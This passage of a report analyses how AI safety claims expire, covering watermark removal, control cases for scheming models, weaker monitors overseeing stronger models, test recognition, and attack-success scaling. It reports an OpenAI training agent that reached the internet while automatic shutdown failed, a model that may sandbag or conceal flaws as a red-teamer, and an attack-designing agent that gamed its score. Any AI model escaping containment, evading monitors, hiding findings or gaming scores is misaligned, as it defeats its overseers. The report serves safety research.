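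Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared five removal attacks on six watermarks. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector found the watermark before the attack and missed it afterwards, and if an automatic judge gave the new text at least 3 points. This changed the ranking of the attacks. Results for SynthID on two models show why:

| Attack on SynthID | Texts detected before | Watermark removed | Removed, with acceptable quality |
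|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token editing | 191 | 186 | 49 |
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 192 | 178 | 170 |

Plain rewriting, which requires almost no skill, had the highest average success rate for each of the six watermarks on the main set of prompts. Token-by-token editing removed watermarks slightly more often, but it usually ruined the text. On SynthID, rewriting succeeded for 76% to 85% of all texts, depending on the model. When Li and colleagues raised the pass mark to 4 points, the rate on the two models in the table fell from 85% to 77%, so the result doesn't depend much on the pass mark.

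The result could still depend on the judge. If human readers rejected 60% of these successes, as they did in Sandcastles, the success rate would fall from 85% to 34%. A 60% rejection rate is probably too high here, because the Sandcastles attacks let errors build up over many steps. The watermarked models were small, though, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model's best work is harder to rewrite without losing quality.

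Other recent results vary with the watermark and the definition of quality. *Vaporizer* (2026) found one scheme fairly resistant and another defenceless against every attack tested. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a trained attacker that evaded detection for more than 97% of responses, while a score for similarity of meaning fell from about 0.96 to 0.78. That loss could be serious for someone disguising a news report, but it may not matter to a student who needs any decent essay.

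Most of the reassurance from Sandcastles no longer holds. It still applies to attackers who make many small edits and rely on a weak judge of text quality, but an attack that worked differently and needed few resources already existed when the study came out. It is still unclear how much the newer attacks lower text quality for human readers. Repeating the human review with text rewritten by a current model would do more to answer this than another automatic benchmark.

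### Attackers who have nothing to remove

All these studies assume that the attacker wants text from the watermarked model in particular. Diaa and colleagues state the assumption openly: the attacker's own model must be worse, or there would be no reason to use the watermarked one. Harel-Canada and colleagues add that an attacker with an equally good model could ignore the watermarked answer and write a new one. Removing a watermark is worth the trouble only if:

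quality of the marked text − quality lost in removal > quality of the best unmarked text available

As open-weight models improve, attackers can produce better text without using the watermarked model. Once that text is as good as the watermarked model's, the watermark no longer restrains them, even if nobody has found a way to remove it. A legal duty to watermark doesn't change this much, because people who run a model on their own computers control how it picks each word and can leave the watermark out. A developer could train the watermark into the weights, but the results of unlearning give little reason to expect such a change to survive further training.

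When the claim expires depends on the task. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, which may matter to someone who wants a difficult technical report. The gap matters much less for spam, fake reviews or a school essay, where the attacker only needs text that is good enough. For those uses the claim may have expired already, while the watermark still restrains people who need frontier quality. A developer can't fix this by improving the watermark, so the claim's expiry condition should refer to the quality of freely available models as well as to new attacks.

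### What the EU marking rules ask for

These limits now have legal consequences. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. According to HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft guidance, the marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

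The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date. Providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A Code of Practice sets out the practical steps. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission's 10 June notice announcing the final text, describes the code as voluntary. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. According to a note by the law firm PLMJ, the markings that signatories may use include signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark that is "difficult to remove". A log of generated text can supplement these but isn't sufficient by itself. How difficult a watermark is to remove depends on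 the attacker, since one that is difficult to remove by changing a few words can be trivial to remove by asking another model to rewrite the page.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The green-list text in the earlier example scored 4.2 at 200 tokens. With the same share of green tokens, a 50-token text would score 2.1, which is too low for a confident accusation.

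Anthropic expects some of Claude's watermark to survive light editing, but not a complete rewrite. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, adds that paraphrase, translation, mixing with other writing or a very short passage can make the watermark undetectable. On several older models, the watermark may also be unreliable when a customer changes certain settings, even if the customer isn't trying to hide anything. In August, CREATe, a university research centre, reported that a developer had released a tool that he said could remove Claude's watermark. Even if the tool works, it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because Anthropic had already conceded that a complete rewrite would remove the watermark.

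In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this is a weak watermark, and it can still be useful. Most people who paste AI text somewhere have no reason to disguise it, so a weak watermark can identify their text. It can also help developers keep AI output out of training data, but it can't show that unmarked text is human-written.

Anthropic currently offers the detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and plans to widen access. Wider access would help readers check what they are reading, but it would also let attackers test their edits. The tests by Diaa and colleagues gave attackers no such access, so they may understate how often attackers would evade a public detector.

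Making a watermark harder to remove can make it easier to misuse. A European Commission study (May 2026) concluded that no existing technique meets all the requirements at once. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can insert malicious content into a genuine answer and the detector will still attribute the result to the provider. Watermarks that prevent such forgery are easy to remove.

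Li and colleagues tested forgery of the green-list watermark, in which the attacker writes new text that the detector wrongly accepts. One method fooled the detector 98% to 100% of the time, but only 47% to 64% of its texts also passed the quality judge. Another method almost never fooled the detector. A provider that calls its watermark robust therefore has to say whether it tested against removal, forgery, or both.

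## Monitoring and containment when the model is the attacker

The attackers so far have been people, or software that people ran. A company that gives AI agents access to its computers also has to plan for an agent that works against the safeguards around it. Those safeguards also have to stop an agent that isn't malicious but pursues its task in a way the developer has forbidden.

Testing is harder when the model is the attacker. The developer makes it stronger with every release, and each generation can work alone for longer. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A human red team has to imitate an attacker with abilities that no person has, such as reading a large codebase in minutes. But the developer knows when the model is about to get stronger, an advantage it lacks with jailbreaks.

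### Inability and control

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is safe even if it might scheme, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)

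The middle factor depends on the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues think the science of judging goals is too immature to support a safety case, so that leaves the other two factors. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't scheme, or that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming even if nobody tried to stop it. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous if left alone but claims that the safeguards would stop it.

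| | Inability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model fails tests of dangerous abilities | A red team playing the model fails to defeat the safeguards |
| Main assumption | The tests drew out the best the model can do | The red team is better at defeating the safeguards than the model is |
| What would void it | The model gains the ability, or can hide it by underperforming on purpose | The model becomes better than the red team at defeating the safeguards |

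One remedy for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is to train the model on good solutions to tasks of the same type as the test. Once it learns to do these well, it should find it very hard to fake failure on new ones. But this works only if the model can't resist the training and the solutions come from someone at least as capable as the model. Solutions from a model that was already sandbagging would teach it to do badly. Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing models each time their general ability rises by a set amount, and treating a sudden stall or drop in dangerous abilities as a warning sign.

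For the control argument, they knew of no reliable way to show that the red team is stronger than the model, but they give reasons why it might be. The red team can learn from failed attacks, whereas a model that tries and fails will usually get caught. The red team can also study the company's security procedures and use weaker, trusted AI systems as assistants. In Jain and colleagues' contests, only attackers with a memory of earlier attempts won, which suggests that the first advantage is large. Still, these are mostly advantages in access and budget, and they don't help if the model can devise an attack that nobody on the red team could.

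Control arguments can also stop holding while the model stays the same. Human reviewers may become less vigilant after months without an incident, the systems around the model may change, or someone may steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. Balesni and colleagues would therefore have the red team keep proposing attacks after deployment. A judge would decide whether each proposal was serious enough to pause the system immediately or should go to a new test first. They add that the red team needs a reason to look hard, since finding a flaw may delay a release the company wants.

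### Weaker judges and stronger models

Nobody can read everything thousands of agents do, so developers also use AI systems as monitors. The system a developer trusts most may be an older, weaker one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much this weakness matters by having language models play overseer and attacker in four games.

They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess:

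overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the attacker wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This let them estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an attacker 400 points above it in general ability.

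| Game | The overseer's job | Who gained from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group by discussion and voting | Both, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has planted in a program | Both, attackers more | 10.0% |
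| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer, but hardly the attacker | 9.4% |

Debate's result, which seems the best, can't be compared directly with the others because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. As an invented example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an attacker of equal general ability, each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role, and the target model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. A single check would succeed 9% of the time. Four checks, each across a 200-point gap, would each succeed 76% of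 the time, and all four would succeed 33% of the time. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a mistake in one real check could carry over into the next.

The percentages are poor forecasts for real monitoring. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as attackers, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. Another model narrated the Wargames and decided who won. The planted faults were simple and often obvious to a person, and the team assumed that the two debaters wouldn't work together to fool the judge. The estimates also extend straight lines fitted to the ratings, although in a simple counting game that the team used as a check, ratings stopped rising once models found the perfect strategy.

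The attackers' gains in Backdoor Code are also less alarming than they appear in the table. Stronger models planted more working faults, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the reviewer. The trend therefore mainly reflects programming skill and may level off when nearly every model can write a working fault. Still, greater ability favoured the overseer in some games and the attacker in another, which is good reason to state the gap in ability between a monitor and the model it watches, and to measure that gap for the job in question.

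### Properties that may not last

Monitors also depend on features of today's models that no developer has promised to keep. *Loss of Oversight*, a review by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that UK AISI announced on 21 May 2026, draws on the literature and on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concludes that the current foundations of oversight will probably erode unless developers act.

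AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. Much of this depends on models reasoning in text that a monitor can read. If a developer switched to an architecture that reasons entirely in the model's internal states, the monitor would have no reasoning to read. Oversight also depends on models having a limited ability to game tests, and on researchers being able to interpret what happens inside the models.

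The experts disagreed about how serious this is. Some of the disagreement was over whether architectures with hidden reasoning will become dominant. They also disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm if no one could see its reasoning, a question that bears directly on control arguments. Other disagreements were about whether staged temptations reveal much about a model's real behaviour, and whether a model trained to be honest and transparent would stay that way in ordinary use.

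This is a survey of informed opinion, so it can't establish when any particular method will fail, but it does suggest possible expiry conditions. For example, a safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning could lapse when the reasoning stops being readable, but someone would have to measure readability for every new model. AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many properties like this one, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

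### When the model recognises a test

Models have already become better at gaming tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as performing better but also avoiding monitoring better.

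A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. But if it might, a clean result is worth less, for the same reason that a clean result from a careless grader is worth less. Suppose the model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and recognises a share r of them. Then n tests without misbehaviour give this upper bound on how often it misbehaves in situations that it takes to be real:

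bound ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

A thousand tests without a failure normally give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of them as tests (an invented share), only the other 100 would count as evidence, and the bound would rise to 3%. Evaluators can't simply measure that share, because the model can recognise a test without showing it.

Even a model that can't recognise tests could pass them and still misbehave in deployment. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model might believe a staged opportunity was real and still decide that it wasn't worth the risk, or might act on such opportunities very rarely. A model that misbehaved on one opportunity in 10,000 would get through a thousand tests without incident about 90% of the time, but would misbehave about a hundred times over a million real opportunities.

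### OpenAI's containment in autumn 2026

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities. It could no longer rely on an inability argument, which assumes that a model is too weak to do serious damage, so it had to rely on safeguards.

OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it suspended much of its research use of frontier models, and it later halted some training for two weeks. The August rules tied the safeguards to the strength of the attacker. Models at least as capable as a model called Sol required automated monitoring whenever they used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For Astra, OpenAI extended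 the monitoring to all tool use. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

That summer, before redeploying a model inside the company, OpenAI tested its new safeguards, including a monitor, by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. Like testing against a fixed list of known jailbreaks, this gave good evidence about failures that had already happened but much less about new ones.

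On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have been offline gained limited access to the internet and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a news agency report, OpenAI explained that its safety case had relied on the model having no route to the live internet, and on monitoring to catch any successful attempt to get there.

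The assumption about access was wrong, but the one about detection held. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the August rules, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. Detection was useful only if something then stopped the run, so shutdown should have been listed as a separate assumption and tested separately.

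OpenAI stopped the run and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more red teaming. Training resumed on 1 October. In effect, the safety case had expired when one of its assumptions failed, and OpenAI had to test again before it could rely on a new safety case.

The new claim is stronger. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation, which the company's strongest models had attacked with a large computing budget. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the internet. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying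 error in February but had not released a new version. Containment therefore depends partly on software that OpenAI doesn't control, and the discovery of another flaw in that software could invalidate the claim at any time.

OpenAI's use of its strongest models as the red team addresses the main weakness of human testers, because these models have much the same abilities as the model they stand in for. They could also make far more attempts than a model in training could expect to make unnoticed. The red team therefore had a wide margin in the number of attempts but little or no margin in skill. During a training run, the new model can even become more skilled than the red team, since training is meant to produce a model more capable than the existing ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, says that its strongest models now test the containment continually, which helps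 as long as they keep up with the model in training.

Sandbagging is also a problem with an AI red team, because a model that might scheme could leave a flaw out of its report. OpenAI's agents reported serious flaws, but they may not have reported everything they found. Outside testers provide a partial check. According to Reuters, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

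The claim needs renewing with each model because earlier tests were against a weaker attacker. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, makes a similar point. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says such documents are hard to make rigorous partly because each level of capability brings new complexity.

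Even a small risk for each model adds up over a series of them. Engels and colleagues propose measuring this as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control throughout falls to 50%:

half-life = time between models × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that a new model permanently escapes control. If p were 5% and a developer trained six new models a year (both figures are invented), the half-life would be a little over two years. If p were 1%, it would be more than eleven years. The formula counts only irreversible failures, so it excludes the September incident, which OpenAI stopped the same day.

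## How attack success changes as attackers improve

To estimate when a safety claim will expire, a developer needs to know how much attack success rises with attackers' ability and how fast that ability is growing. Researchers have measured the effect of ability fairly well for one kind of attack. Estimates of the growth rate are rougher, and most come from tasks other than attacking safeguards.

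### Success depends on the gap in ability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of language models. The attacker wrote messages meant to persuade the target to answer a harmful request, using four types of attack that imitate what human red teamers do in a chat window. The 29 targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. Most models refuse to act as attackers, so the researchers first trained 22 open-weight models not to refuse.

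Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues had used with human attackers. A request counted as a success if a grader model not used in the attack rated any attempt as successful. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful attack type.

They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from engineering to law, and defined the capability gap as:

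capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of a model's remaining errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes only a fiftieth, and the logit treats the first as a much bigger step. For most targets, the logit of the success rate then rose in a straight line with the gap. The median line across the targets was:

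logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored 0.62. Against a target that scores 0.80, its gap, measured in logits, is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90, and the line gives a success rate of about 9% (a logit of −2.34). A later attacker that scored 0.85 would have a gap of +0.35 and a predicted success rate of 45% against the same target.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
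|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.35 | 45% |
| 0.898 (assumed human) | 0.80 | +0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 (assumed human) | 0.90 | −0.02 | 30% |
| 0.898 (assumed human) | 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |

It may be easier to think in odds. If an attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly double while the target stays the same, the odds of a successful attack go up by a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3. (The Elo formula behind the oversight games has the same shape, with game results in place of exam scores.)

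### Weaker testers and weaker old models

A deployed model becomes easier to attack as attackers improve, even if nobody changes it. In the example, the target stayed at 0.80 and its safeguards stayed the same, but the success rate rose fivefold because the attacker was better. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that providers should retest their deployed systems whenever somebody releases a substantially stronger open model. A developer could make such a release an expiry condition in a safety claim.

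A human tester whose skill stays fixed succeeds less often as target models improve. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red teamer would score 0.898 on the exam and would not improve. On the median line, that person succeeds on 64% of requests against a model that scores 0.80, but only 11% against one that scores 0.95.

Using the same people to test each new model could easily mislead a developer. If the testers succeed less often each time, the developer may report that its safeguards are getting better, when the decline is partly due to the models becoming more capable relative to the testers. The falling success rates would still be accurate for unaided humans, but they would not apply to an attacker who has help from a strong model.

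Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their exam scores in subjects such as psychology and health, and less strongly with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion explains this, but the correlation is weak evidence because the models improve at nearly everything together. If persuasion does matter, a new model that is much more persuasive but no better at mathematics would be a more dangerous attacker than its overall exam score suggests.

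### Where the curve may fail

Four early Llama models, the three in the Llama 2 family and the small Llama 3, resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, so the researchers left them out of the median line. The Llama 2 models also had a reputation for refusing harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 had apparently been trained against attacks. These exceptions show that heavy safety training can protect a model from much stronger attackers, although Meta's later models returned to the general trend.

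The exceptions also show that the target's exam score is a poor measure of its defences. The formula has no term for a classifier, which a developer can retrain without changing the model's score. In UK AISI's analysis of a public attack competition, a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The link may be much stronger in Panfilov and colleagues' data because their targets covered a very wide range of ability and all had the same protective system prompt.

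The study covers only attacks that resemble human persuasion. It leaves out attacks like UK AISI's on Constitutional Classifiers, which needed only to know whether each request was blocked. An attacker's exam score may not predict how well it does with that kind of attack. A small model trained specifically as an attacker could also do far better than its score implies. Within the study, the better attack types moved the curve in the attacker's favour and made it steeper. When the researchers repeated one attack on a different set of harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often, though the curve kept its shape. The percentages in the table are therefore much less reliable than the trend that stronger attackers succeed more often.

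The researchers fitted a curve to Qwen2.5 targets, and it closely predicted how often attacks worked on Google's and OpenAI's best reasoning models, which were not used in the fit. But those models were all more capable than every attacker, so this result supports the curve only where the attacker is weaker than the target. The study included no attacker as strong as the 0.85 in the example.

The forecast becomes less reliable as models approach the exam's maximum score. On the median line, the assumed human succeeds on 2.3% of requests against a model that scores 0.98 and on 0.7% against one that scores 0.99. That one-point difference cuts the forecast by about two thirds, and a few faulty exam questions could account for it. Using the curve for frontier models would require a harder test of ability and refitting the line.

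### AI agents that devise attacks

The attackers in these pairs used attacks people had designed. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could design better ones. The agents, including Claude Code, had a library of more than 30 published attack methods, their results and a program for scoring new methods. They ran about a hundred experiments without human direction. The attacks require access to the target's weights, so the findings concern open-weight models.

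| Target | Best earlier method | Best agent-devised method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

The methods had the same computing budget in the final tests, so the improvement came from better design. In an indexed claim, this counts as an increase in the attacker's skill. A claim that specified only a computing budget would not have covered this change.

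The 80% figure is slightly inflated. There were only 40 test requests, and the researchers chose which of the agents' variants to report by its score on those same requests. But a separate run had reached 75%, and the agent that reached 80% couldn't see that run's work, so the gain over 48% is unlikely to be luck.

The attacks on Meta-SecAlign are more worrying because they worked even though the agents had developed them on unrelated models, for a task that had nothing to do with prompt injection. A developer therefore can't assume that attackers will need months of practice on its model before they become dangerous.

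The agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, and they did much worse without the library. In one run, an agent that had run out of improvements began to game its own score, which did not make the attack more effective on new requests. These limits are not very reassuring, because real attackers can read the published methods too. They also don't need the best closed model, since Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

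*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand such agents. That seems right for defences in open-weight models, because the agents are available and an attacker can run them in private. Defences in hosted models would need a different test, because these attacks require the weights.

### How fast attackers gain

METR, the evaluator that had reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring, tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. METR (2026) had reported that they doubled around every seven months between 2019 and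 2025, which is a little over threefold per year.

The measurement of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

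It is less clear that the trend will continue at this pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, already reported a tenfold yearly increase and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. The pace could also increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a separate METR assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

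Others doubt that these tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than the trend predicts. METR also found that models were weak at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

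Which of these rates applies to attackers depends on how quickly they can check their work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer and developers can train models by trial and error. Getting past a filter is a similar task, because the attacker learns at once whether the filter blocked the message. Attackers have no such quick way to check whether the model's advice about a pathogen would work in a laboratory. So they may improve considerably faster at defeating safeguards than at using what they obtain.

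Hacking is closer to METR's tasks, and AISI has measured it separately. In AISI's tests, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and the doubling had sped up over time. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

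The lag between frontier and open models matters because no provider can ban someone who runs a downloaded model. Open models that people can run at home are not much further behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

Attackers can also get more from a model they already have by letting it work for longer. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power during a test changed how difficult a task it could solve and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. If a red team gives its agents less computing power than real attackers would use, the safety margin may be smaller than the team thinks, or there may be none.

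### How long a margin lasts

Growth rates like these make it possible to estimate how long a margin will last. Suppose that attackers start with strength s and double it every d months. After t months, their strength is s × 2^(t/d). If the red team had a margin of m, its strength was m × s. Attackers catch up when s × 2^(t/d) = m × s, and solving for t gives:

lifetime = doubling time × log₂(margin)

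If the red team was eight times as strong as the attacker described in the claim, and attackers double in strength every 3.6 months, the margin lasts for three doublings, or 10.8 months.

| Margin | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 8 | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| 100 | 12 months | 24 months | 47 months |

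These are illustrations, because nobody has shown that skill at attacking safeguards grows at the same rate as METR's time horizons. "Eight times as strong" also has no clear meaning without a unit. If the margin is measured in task length, the growth rate must be too. A red team with eight times an attacker's budget may be able to complete only slightly longer tasks.

Doubling the red team's strength extends the claim's lifetime by only one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at METR's rate, whether the initial margin was 2 or 100. An error in the estimated doubling time has a larger effect, because the lifetime is proportional to it. If attackers' strength doubles every 1.8 months instead, the claim with a margin of 8 expires after less than six months.

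In some cases a developer can estimate how long its claim will last from how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Suppose its red team used the best closed model available, and the claim covers only attackers limited to open models. By AISI's figures for hacking, those attackers will have an equally capable model in four to seven months. At METR's rate, that head start gives a margin of only about 2 to 4, so for the claim to last a year, the red team needs some other advantage, such as knowledge of how the safeguards work.

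The formula also treats the safeguard as fixed. That is true of weights that people have already downloaded, but a hosted model's developer can keep improving its defences. If the defences get stronger too, only the difference between the two rates uses up the margin:

lifetime = log₂(margin) / (1/attackers' doubling time − 1/defenders' doubling time)

If attackers' strength doubles every 3.6 months and defenders' every 7.2 (an invented rate), a margin of 8 lasts 21.6 months, compared with 10.8 if defenders don't improve. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, the formula gives no expiry date. In UK AISI's two biological misuse tests, the time to develop a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours, which shows that defenders can sometimes improve faster than attackers. Attackers also improve less smoothly than the formula assumes, since a newly published technique can be worth several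 doublings to weak attackers.

Success can also climb long before attackers reach the red team's level. On Panfilov and colleagues' median line, an attacker who starts with a 9% success rate reaches 24% after doubling their odds of a correct exam answer, and 51% after doubling them again. A claim that allows a success rate of at most 20% would fail before the first of those doublings was complete. (The doublings here are in exam odds, and nobody has measured how many months one takes.)

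### What the same attack costs later

A safety claim can state the attacker's budget in dollars, but a dollar buys more AI each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with another OpenAI model.

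FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by random search would cost at least $14,200. If the cost of that attack fell 13-fold a year, this minimum would drop to about $1,100 after one year and $300 after 18 months. A safety claim about attackers with $1,000 to spend could then expire after little more than a year.

But the 13-fold rate is an average. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary by method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites some from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the prices of thousands of models for quality and found that they fell 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half.

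| Assumed yearly fall in price | After one year | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same model's own price) | $12,800 | $12,200 |
| About half (Zhu's quality-adjusted index) | $6,800 | $4,800 |
| 4.7-fold | $3,000 | $1,400 |
| 13-fold | $1,100 | $300 |

The slowest of these price declines may be the most relevant to an attack on a particular hosted model. An attacker who sends thousands of messages to Fable 5 has to pay Anthropic's price for it, even if a rival model is cheaper. Zhu found that the posted price of a given model falls by only about 10% a year. The steeper declines apply to the attacker's own tools, such as a model that writes the attacks or grades the replies. They apply more fully to attacks on open-weight models, because the attacker can choose the cheapest place to run the target.

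Longer attacks may not get cheaper, even when attackers use their own tools. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more text per task. An attacker who switches to such a model might pay as much as before but succeed more often, and a safety claim that gives the attacker's budget only in dollars would not reflect that increase.

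## A worked safety case for misuse safeguards

A developer that knows when attackers will catch up still has to estimate how much harm they would then do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete argument from red-team results to expected harm. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group Redwood Research and elsewhere, and Clymer had also led the 2024 paper on safety cases.

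The developer in the paper is hypothetical and offers an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Instead, the developer has to show that the assistant with its safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths or money per year. The paper doesn't specify the type of harm, though some of its evidence refers to pathogens. The safeguards are refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily updates against new jailbreaks.

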